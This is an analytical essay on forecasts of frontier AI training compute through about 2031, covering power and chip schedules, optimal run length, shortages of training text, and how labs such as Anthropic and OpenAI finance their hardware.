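Training compute growth would fall from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15, making it about 3.7 times slower. At that rate, repeating the increase from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

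### A milder slowdown

A reply in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028* splits growth by supply instead of by money:

training compute = chip speed per unit of area × area of chips produced × share of those chips in one run × training time

In the reply's forecast for the next few years, chip efficiency grows 1.35x a year, chip production 1.65x, and the share of the world's chips used in one run 1.5x. With training time unchanged, compute per run grows 3.3x a year, about the same as Nesov's rate. After the boom, the forecast is for efficiency to grow 1.2x a year and production 1.3x, with the share fixed, so compute per run grows 1.56x a year. Growth therefore slows by a factor of 2.8 instead of 3.7, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045 instead of 2050.

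The respondent suspected that the gap came from chip makers' profit margins, which should fall once demand stops soaring. Nesov answered that margains account for at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would be a one-time saving of under three of the 22 years. If prices fell before 2029, the contrast with the years after would be even sharper. He gave more weight to the fact that the largest companies will be richer in 2050 than in 2028, and he could imagine one of them building an $840 billion system by 2050, in 2025 dollars. That implies spending growth of about 1.1 times a year on top of the 1.4 for price-performance, so he and the respondent ended up at nearly the same rate. Nesov expects an uneven path, and pictures a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower base.

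Another reader thought both rates could be too high, because better chips take ever more research money and research budgets will level off if chip sales do. Nesov uses 1.4 as an anchor from a long trend, and doesn't claim that anyone can derive it for the 2030s. For the period up to 2031, the choice between 1.4 and 1.56 hardly matters compared with the date the slowdown begins, since after three years the two rates give results that differ by a factor of less than 1.4.

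The leading labs' share of the world's AI compute gives a rough idea of when they will no longer be able to outgrow the total supply. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Its compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% by mid-2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

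### The 2026 schedule

Nesov's newer projection goes year by year and starts from electricity. For each model, he estimates how much power a leading AI company has at the end of the previous year, how much of it the company can spare for one pretraining run, and which chips the run will use. He assumes that every run lasts three months and uses FP8 at 40% utilization.

| Model | Company's total power | Power for pretraining | Chips | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
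|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1–2 GW | 0.3 GW | H100 or Trainium2 | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | 3–4 GW | 1 GW | Blackwell | 6e27 |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 3 GW | Blackwell | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 17 GW | 5 GW | Rubin | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 28 GW | 7 GW | Rubin | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 40 GW | 11 GW | Feynman, the generation after Rubin | 2.2e29 |

For the 2028 model, a gigawatt powers about 400,000 Blackwell chips, so three gigawatts power 1.2 million. Each has a peak FP8 speed of 5e15 FLOP per second:

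1.2 million × 5e15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.9e28 FLOP

Training compute in the schedule grows 15-fold from 2026 to 2028, or 3.9 times a year, and 11-fold from 2028 to 2031, or 2.2 times a year. The last large jump comes in 2029, when compute grows fourfold, mostly because Rubin does about two and a half times as much FP8 arithmetic per gigawatt as Blackwell. From 2029 to 2031 it grows only 1.7 times a year, not far from the long-run rate in the reply to the 2025 essay.

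The slowdown comes from slower growth in a company's power, shown in the table's second column. That power roughly triples during 2027, then grows by a factor of 1.7 in 2028, 1.6 in 2029 and 1.4 in 2030. Nesov bases the later values on SemiAnalysis's forecast of the world's AI compute, and he keeps pretraining's share at a quarter to a third throughout. The figures would rise in proportion if construction were faster or a company put half its chips into one run.

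The 10-gigawatt figure for late 2027 has some independent support. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, though company plans like this have fallen behind schedule before.

No single site will have 3 gigawatts in time for the 2028 model. Epoch AI's projection for the first phase of Hyperion, in early 2028, implies about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power. A developer would have to split the run between sites, which would exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters that each site computes. For a 2-gigawatt run on a very large model, Nesov put the traffic at 80 terabytes every 2.7 seconds, or 240 terabits per second, and up to about eight times more if the developer sends the gradients at higher precision. A pair of optical fibers carries 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the run needs between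 4 and 70 pairs. Overland cables contain hundreds of pairs, but a company that hasn't arranged capacity in advance may struggle to get it quickly.

### The two projections on equal terms

It's hard to tell from the raw figures whether Nesov raised or lowered his forecast, because the two versions measure runs differently. The 2025 version gives 5e28 FLOP for 2028, and the newer one gives 2e28 for 2028 and 8e28 for 2029. The older version dates a run by the year of its hardware, and the newer one by the year the model comes out, which is usually a year later. The older version also counts in BF16 and assumes runs last half a month longer. The next table converts both to BF16, three-month runs and the model's release year.

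| Model | 2025 projection (FLOP) | 2026 schedule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.4e27 | 3e27 |
| 2028 | 1.2e28 | 1e28 |
| 2029 | 4.7e28 | 1.8e28 |
| 2030 | 6.6e28 | 2.3e28 |
| 2031 | 9.2e28 | 5e28 |

The last two values in the older column assume spending stays flat from 2028. The newer column halves the FP8 figures for H100, Trainium2 and Blackwell and divides those for Rubin by 4.4, the ratio of its FP8 speed to its BF16 speed. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the ratio for Feynman, so the value for 2031 assumes it is also 4.4.

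The projections agree closely up to 2028. For 2029 the newer one is lower by a factor of 2.6, because it replaces the $140 billion system with 5 gigawatts of Rubin chips, which deliver only slightly more BF16 compute per gigawatt than Blackwell. In the newer projection, BF16 training compute grows by a factor of 1.7 a year after 2028, and a model with 2,000 times GPT-4's compute arrives in 2031 instead of 2029. Nesov had doubts about the 2028 system from the start, writing in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028* that he heard too little talk of 5-gigawatt sites to be sure of them and that 2 gigawatts seemed more likely.

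DeepSeek's tests on smaller models suggest that FP8 operations are nearly as useful as BF16 ones. If so, the FP8 schedule is the better guide to what the 2029 model could do. The BF16 column better shows how fast compute can keep growing, because chip designers can't keep moving to smaller number formats for long.

### The AI 2027 forecast and the fivefold trend

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the hardware behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. It uses the same factors as the reply to Nesov. It projects that chip efficiency will grow by a factor of 1.35 a year and production by 1.65, so the world's stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The leading company's share of that stock grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so its compute grows by a factor of 3.4. The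 scenario's fictional models use the following amounts of compute, in a 16-bit format.

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 1e28 more |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 1e28 more |

Dean's forecast of chip supply has held up well so far. It put the world total at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which 12 to 16 million were running. His forecast of training runs has been less accurate. Estimates for Claude Mythos range from about 5e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP in 16-bit terms, while the forecast's Agent-1, which finishes training at about the same time, uses three to eight times as much compute. There were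 enough chips for a run of that size, but as far as outsiders can tell, no developer used that many on one model for that long.

Agent-2 also looks much larger than the 2027 model in Nesov's schedule, at 2e28 FLOP compared with 3e27 in BF16. Most of the difference comes from training time. Agent-2 trains for almost a year, and three months at the same pace would give about 5e27. Dean also includes post-training, which in the forecast takes 60% of training compute in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027, whereas Nesov counts only pretraining. The two forecasters therefore expect similar hardware but disagree about how much of it a company will devote to a single model. The evidence from 2026 counts against this part of Dean's forecast, which he calls a best guess.

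The FP8 schedule can also be compared with the trend of fivefold yearly growth in training compute, for which Epoch AI gives a range of four to six. FP8 is the right schedule for this comparison because the trend mixes number formats.

| Spring of | Fivefold growth from GPT-4 (FLOP) | Fourfold growth from GPT-4 (FLOP) | Nesov's schedule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.3e28 | 5.4e27 | 6e27 |
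| 2028 | 6.6e28 | 2.2e28 | 2e28 |
| 2029 | 3.3e29 | 8.6e28 | 8e28 |
| 2030 | 1.6e30 | 3.4e29 | 1e29 |
| 2031 | 8.2e30 | 1.4e30 | 2.2e29 |

Up to 2029 the schedule follows the bottom of Epoch AI's range almost exactly. By 2031 it reaches only a sixth of the compute that fourfold growth would give, and 1/37 of what fivefold growth would give. If developers use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the totals double. The 2027 model would then be about on the fivefold trend, but the 2031 model would still be far below it.

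Epoch AI doesn't expect its own trend to last either. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars and uncertain returns will move in smaller steps and want to see what one model earns before they pay for the next. Larger projects also take longer to turn into products, so each step takes more time. Unlike Nesov's budget ceiling, this mechanism could slow growth well before anyone runs out of money.

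### How long a run can last

Nesov assumes that each training run takes about three months, but actual runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The share since 2020 looks smaller, because 1.4 times a year is about a fifth of fivefold annual growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

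Longer training eventually stops paying, because a run is tied to the methods and chips it started with. A developer who waits can start with better ones. Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date T, that it lasts L years, and that algorithms and hardware together improve at a rate g. The effective compute of the finished model is then proportional to:

L × e^(g(T − L))

Lengthening the run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because the run has to start earlier. The product is greatest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithmic progress to be 3x a year and hardware progress to be 1.35x a year, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and L ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If leading runs keep lengthening at the current rate, they will reach that length around May 2027.

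Both results are rough. The 90% interval for the longest sensible run is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and for the date it is August 2025 to September 2029. Algorithmic progress is estimated at between two- and sixfold a year, a range wide enough to move the limit by months. Small changes in length near the optimum also make little difference, so a developer who trains for 11 months, the length Dean gives for Agent-2, loses only a few per cent compared with the best length.

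If training time stops growing and nothing replaces it, growth in training compute falls from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, which happens to be the rate in Nesov's 2025 essay. Developers could make up the loss by adding chips faster. Runs could also be larger than his figures. A company that stretched the 2028 run from three months to 8.6 months would get almost three times as much compute, about 5.7e28 FLOP, but it would have to use 3 gigawatts for most of a year and could make this gain only once.

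If algorithmic progress fell to half its present pace, measured in orders of magnitude, developers would gain less by waiting to start a training run, and the best run length would rise to 14 months. Nesov also expects longer runs once hardware grows more slowly, which would slightly offset the slowdown.

### Running short of text

A developer with the compute for the 2028 model may not have enough text to train it. The amount needed depends on how sparse the model is. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 times as many total as active parameters, Nesov estimates that the best ratio is 240 training tokens per active parameter. He bases this on Meta's finding that about 40 tokens per parameter was best for Llama 3, which uses all its parameters on every token, and on experiments that found 30-fold sparsity raises the best ratio about sixfold.

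With N active parameters and D = 240N tokens, the compute formula gives:

2e28 = 6 × N × 240N, so N ≈ 3.7 trillion and D ≈ 900 trillion

Nesov assumes that a developer has at most 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. The run therefore needs 4.5 times as much data as is available.

The easiest remedy is to train on the same data more than once. *Slowdown After 2028* cites experiments in which repeating data up to about five times worked almost as well as having five times as much new data, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. A developer can also make the model larger than the ideal and train it on fewer tokens. Nesov divides the 4.5-fold shortfall equally between the two methods, so each accounts for a factor of 2.1, the square root of 4.5. The developer trains a model with 2.1 times as many active parameters, 7.9 trillion, and goes through the 200 trillion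 tokens 2.1 times. The compute stays at 2e28 FLOP.

By the same method, the 2031 model, which would ideally train on about 3,000 trillion tokens, needs only 3.9 passes through the data. This is more hopeful than Nesov's 2025 projection, in which a 5e28 FLOP run repeated 100 trillion tokens 14 times. He doubted that would work well. He now assumes twice as much data, and making the model larger than ideal compensates for part of the shortfall. However, the model then has 48 trillion active parameters, four times the ideal number, so each token takes four times as much compute to process.

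One objection is that the experiments on repetition used fewer than a trillion tokens. A dataset hundreds of times larger may already contain the same facts and explanations many times in different words, so further passes over it could help less. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already account for some of this overlap, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

Sparse models need less compute than dense models, which use all their parameters, but they need more data. At the sparsity Nesov assumes for 2028, a sparse model gets about six times as much out of each FLOP as a dense one. But with 2e28 FLOP it would need 900 trillion tokens, compared with only about 365 trillion for the dense model. Nesov expects models to become sparser between 2026 and 2028, which alone should double their effective compute. Combined with the 15-fold increase in raw compute, this would raise effective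 compute 30-fold. He guesses that the shortage of data reduces the increase to about 20-fold, so he still expects sparsity to help, but less than it would with unlimited text.

Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training other models, could fill the gap in principle. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses at least 20% of its compute to produce it. The compute needed depends mostly on how much of the output is good enough to keep. Generating each token takes two operations per active parameter, so a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, Nesov's estimate for 2026, would need about 1.8e27 FLOP to write the missing 700 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the compute for the 2028 run. If the developer keeps only one token in 16, Dean's guess for GPT-4o, the total rises to 2.9e28 FLOP, more than the run itself.

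The quality of synthetic data is a greater worry than its cost. As a reader of *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out, a developer can't just train on a thousand trillion tokens written by a model and expect a better model. The reader thought synthetic data most promising in mathematics and programming, where a program can remove wrong answers before training. RL already works best in those fields, so synthetic data may help least in the subjects where models most need new text.

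All these calculations depend on the assumed 200 trillion tokens. The largest data sets that developers had disclosed by early 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. With 20 quadrillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range, which includes images and video, there would be no shortage before 2031. With only 40 trillion, the 2028 model would need 4.7 times the ideal number of parameters and 4.7 passes over the data, which is just inside the range where repetition works well. The ratio of 240 tokens per parameter could also be too low. One recent scaling study found that the best ratio rises with compute, which would make the shortage worse, but its experiments stopped at 3e21 FLOP, almost seven orders of magnitude below the 2028 run.

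## Whether the money will keep coming

Someone has to pay for the training runs that forecasters project for 2028 and later. If a developer wants four times as much compute every year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing speed each year, its spending has to grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or about 2.7, every year. A developer can do this for a while even if the rest of the industry grows more slowly. But once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, the industry's total spending has to grow at that rate too.

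Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital expenditure (capex) in 2027, which covers chips, data centers and their power supply. The table shows that figure growing 2.7 times a year and 1.7 times a year. The second rate is about how fast the largest technology companies have been raising their capex.

| Year | Capex growing 2.7x a year | Capex growing 1.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
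| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of what the world economy produces in a year, so $19 trillion would be around a sixth. It thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Spending growth of 1.7 times a year would still support compute growth of about 2.5 times a year.

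### What the cloud companies spend

Most of the money comes from a few companies that build data centers to use or rent out. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned in October 2026 to spend $720–740 billion on capex that year. In January they had planned to spend a little over $640 billion. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% of their total for 2024. That total was therefore about $250 billion, and the October plans imply growth of 1.7 times a year since then. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, not a lack of cash.

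These companies used to pay for their data centers out of their own income. In the first nine months of 2025, the four had $144 billion of operating cash left after capex. In the same period a year later they had $1.3 billion left, because capex had risen 93% and operating cash only 24%, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capex of these four and Oracle would overtake their operating cash in the third quarter, and it did. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* found from company filings that the five had spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, and that only Microsoft had generated enough to cover its own spending.

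The companies have filled the gap by returning less money to shareholders and by borrowing. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

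The gap will widen quickly if these trends continue. At the pace of the first nine months, the four companies will generate about $660 billion of operating cash in 2026. If cash keeps growing 24% a year and capex 70%, they will generate about $1 trillion in 2028 and spend $2.1 trillion on capex, so outside investors will have to supply half the money. LaC News24 reports a milder Bank of America estimate for 2027, with capex of up to $1.16 trillion and a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

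### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend and earn

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so much of the cloud companies' capex shows up later in the labs' compute bills, and adding the two sums would count the same chips twice. Some of the figures for the labs are much more reliable than others.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Epoch AI; quarterly company accounts are normally unaudited |
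| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | About $50 billion | Testimony by OpenAI's president; a plan |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2028 | $121 billion | Internal forecast in confidential documents |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Stock-market filing; normally unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press reports |

Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the 2.7-fold yearly growth needed to sustain fourfold growth in compute.

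OpenAI's forecast for research compute is slightly less ambitious. OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* gives the $121 billion forecast for 2028 and says that OpenAI expected to burn $85 billion of cash that year. Measured from the $9 billion that Epoch AI projected for 2025, research spending would grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, enough to buy about 3.5 times as much compute each year. That is faster than the 1.8-fold growth between Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025. A rising share of OpenAI's compute went to customers in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and customers each used roughly half that year.

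Revenue has grown even faster than the compute bills. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The sum is imprecise because the two companies count some sales differently. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its own cut, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* notes that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google and that OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030.

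A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its actual revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate reached $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.59 billion, according to the company filing described in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The filing also shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, which is close to the $65 billion run rate that the press, citing unnamed sources, had reported for the end of July.

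Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure expenses rose 4.3-fold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for those months, but News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, so the loss is weak evidence about whether selling Claude is profitable.

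The operating result is more informative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter profit of $974 million. Anthropic blamed expensive compute bought at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Quarterly revenue growth also slowed, from 144% to 47%. But 47% a quarter still compounds to about 4.7-fold growth a year, well above the 2.7-fold growth that fourfold compute growth requires.

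### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

The labs are taking a growing share of the world's compute, so their bills can grow threefold or fourfold a year while the cloud companies' capex grows 1.7-fold. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest, which Epoch calls the labs' headroom, went to other AI developers, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, models for images and biology, and other uses.

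In the example given earlier, the two labs quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share grows from 20% to 40% in 2.5 years and to about 80% in five. It would pass 100% after 5.6 years, so before then either the labs have to slow down or the industry has to speed up.

That example may be generous. In November, Epoch AI reported that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, not threefold. If the labs still quadrupled their compute each year, their share of the world's capacity would grow by a factor of 1.54 a year, doubling in 1.6 years and reaching 80% in 3.2. Counting from the end of 2025, they would have little room left to increase their share by early 2029.

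Other large developers want the same chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together they have 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide. If all five increased their computing capacity a third faster than the world as a whole, their combined share would reach 80% between mid-2027 and the summer of 2028. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are rough because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how they divide their chips between AI models and everything else.

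A lab can also get compute from a rival. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, which is more than it spent on compute in 2025. Deals like this could keep one or two developers growing after the group as a whole can no longer grow, but they are expensive. Epoch AI says that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. For a company that rents its chips, that rise cancels about two thirds of a year's improvement in price-performance.

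### How Anthropic financed $34.5 billion of chips

A developer can pay for its chips with borrowed money if others are willing to lend. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for the plan. The largest part is a $34.5 billion deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips.

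The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company separate from Anthropic that exists only for this transaction. It takes loans from investors, led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, then buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans, and the racks are collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. The investors lend the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment securing it.

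The lease spreads a huge purchase over several years. At an average interest rate of 6%, repaying the whole debt in equal payments over five years would cost about $8.2 billion a year. That is 12% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would have been nearly all of the company's revenue when it announced the plan.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs and profits from selling more, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what the two protected groups of lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

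| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom's guarantee; repaid before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom's guarantee; repaid before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None; repaid last |

The B lenders get 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders for bearing the risk on Anthropic and on the resale value of the racks. On $24 billion, that comes to $660 million a year at the start of the loan. That figure somewhat overstates the value of the guarantee, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

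Anthropic's data centers have similar financing. At five sites, separate project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google has agreed to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the debt still carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suspects that lenders are charging for the risk of construction delays and for the limits on Google's support.

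Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and some of them lent without a guarantee. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, which should make the next deal easier. Anthropic is a favourable case, though, because it has grown faster than any other company of its size. A smaller or slower-growing lab would probably have paid more or borrowed less.

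Anthropic's stock-market listing in November further supports Epoch AI's conclusion. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), at a price above the range it first proposed. With a private sale of another $26 billion, it raised over $107 billion in a month when many investors were turning against AI spending.

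It is less certain that the same structure can grow much larger. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use it for more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would require nearly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom's share of the guarantees would be about $600 billion. Lenders would probably have less confidence in a guarantee of that size than in one for $30 billion. Without a guarantee, they might not lend hundreds of billions even at 8.5%, since they have offered only $4.5 billion on those terms so far. The higher interest rate itself would matter less, because borrowing all $34.5 billion at 8.5% instead of 6% would raise the yearly payments by only about 7%.

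### What could make lenders stop

The most obvious danger is that revenue stops growing. Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than the company's annualized revenue. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, since a shortfall in demand would bankrupt the company. Buying too little also hurts the company, as the third quarter showed.

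Anthropic could survive flat revenue for some time. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity in September, including a credit line, and the listing brought in another $107 billion. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, it would add $288 billion. After paying its commitments for the period, the company would have about $95 billion left, or $5.6 billion a quarter, for salaries and everything else. It spent about $7.5 billion a quarter on those things in late 2026, though some of that was not in cash. So Anthropic might just about meet its commitments through 2030, but it would have no money for further growth, and about half of its commitments would still lie ahead.

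Guarantees are also least reliable when lenders need them most, because anything that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably hurt demand for AI chips generally, and therefore Broadcom and Google. Suppliers also support their customers by investing in them. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. Some of that money will return to them as payment for chips and computing capacity. This is an ordinary way to help a customer grow, but it means that the same event could hurt the borrower, the guarantor and the value of the collateral at the same time. Anthropic warns in its filing that it could lose contracted capacity if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips.

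Chips are poor collateral if they lose value quickly. If the price of a used TPU fell in step with the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, the $34.5 billion of racks would be worth about $15.5 billion after two years, while equal yearly payments would have reduced the debt only to $21.9 billion. If Anthropic defaulted then, the B lenders could absorb $4.5 billion of the $6.4 billion gap, and Broadcom would have to cover the rest. A forced sale in a falling market would bring in even less. In 2026 rental prices rose instead because chips were scarce, but lenders who relied on that shortage when making their loans would be in trouble if it ended.

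### Whether the next tenfold step is worth its price

Sceptics doubt that the returns will justify the spending that further growth in compute requires. Compute that grows fourfold a year increases tenfold in 20 months. Price-performance nearly doubles in that time, so the new compute costs about five times as much as the old. For compute to stay the same share of the developer's costs and revenue, revenue from the models has to grow about fivefold every 20 months.

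The industry's current revenue is small compared with its investment. To recover $1 trillion over five years with a 10% annual return, the owners of the data centers would need about $264 billion a year after running costs. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Data center buildings last longer than five years, and some of the chips earn money in other ways, such as by choosing which advertisements to show. Even so, investors are counting on revenue that doesn't exist yet, and next year's capital spending will increase the amount they need.

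Many investors had noticed this by November 2026. The large technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capex. No such cut had yet come, but companies that rely on outside money for half their capex would find these opinions hard to ignore.

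*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* says it is plausible that the leading labs will run into serious economic limits before July 2033, the date that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus then gave for AGI. It also says there was too little public data to tell whether revenue was growing faster than the need for capital.

Anthropic's filing now supplies some of that data, and it favours the optimists. Revenue rose 13-fold while compute expenses rose 4.3-fold, which is what you would expect if larger models paid for themselves. The two labs together have also exceeded the necessary 2.7-fold growth in each year since 2023. The third quarter was less encouraging, because Anthropic's operating expenses rose faster than its revenue. Without the $2 billion of donation charges, they would have risen about 46%, almost as fast as revenue. Price cuts and discounts also cost the company about $600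 million between the second and third quarters, which suggests that competition will pass some of the gains to customers.

You and Bye consider two explanations for the surge. Coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to attract a wave of customers, as ChatGPT did in late 2022. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 but only threefold in 2024, and revenue from coding agents could slow in the same way once most programmers use them. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open a new market, so that one wave follows another until AI does a large share of all office work. In that case, growth could continue far longer than it has in earlier industries. You and Bye calculate, as a very naive extrapolation, that if revenue kept tripling every year for six years, the labs' revenue would be as large as today's world economy. Growth therefore has to slow within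 a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

Customers' plans give the sceptics little support so far. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73% expected to raise it over the next year. The survey is better evidence against a collapse in 2027 than for a fivefold rise by 2028, since the 73% would include a company that expected to raise its budget by only 20%.

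Money therefore looks like a weak constraint on the training runs of 2027 and probably 2028. Companies have already signed many of the leases and raised much of the debt for the hardware those runs will use. To pay for later runs, the labs will need both rapid revenue growth and investors who believe it will continue. They will need these at about the time they can no longer increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

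An investment bust would slow compute growth sharply without stopping it. If the world's compute had grown 2.6-fold a year for several years and capex then stopped rising, total compute would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, assuming nobody retired old chips. If capex instead fell by half and stayed there, growth would be about 1.5-fold a year. Bankrupt companies' chips would also remain in their data centers, and a developer that still had cash could rent them cheaply for a large training run.

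## Whether enough chips and memory can be made

Chip production limits training compute, however much money developers have. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

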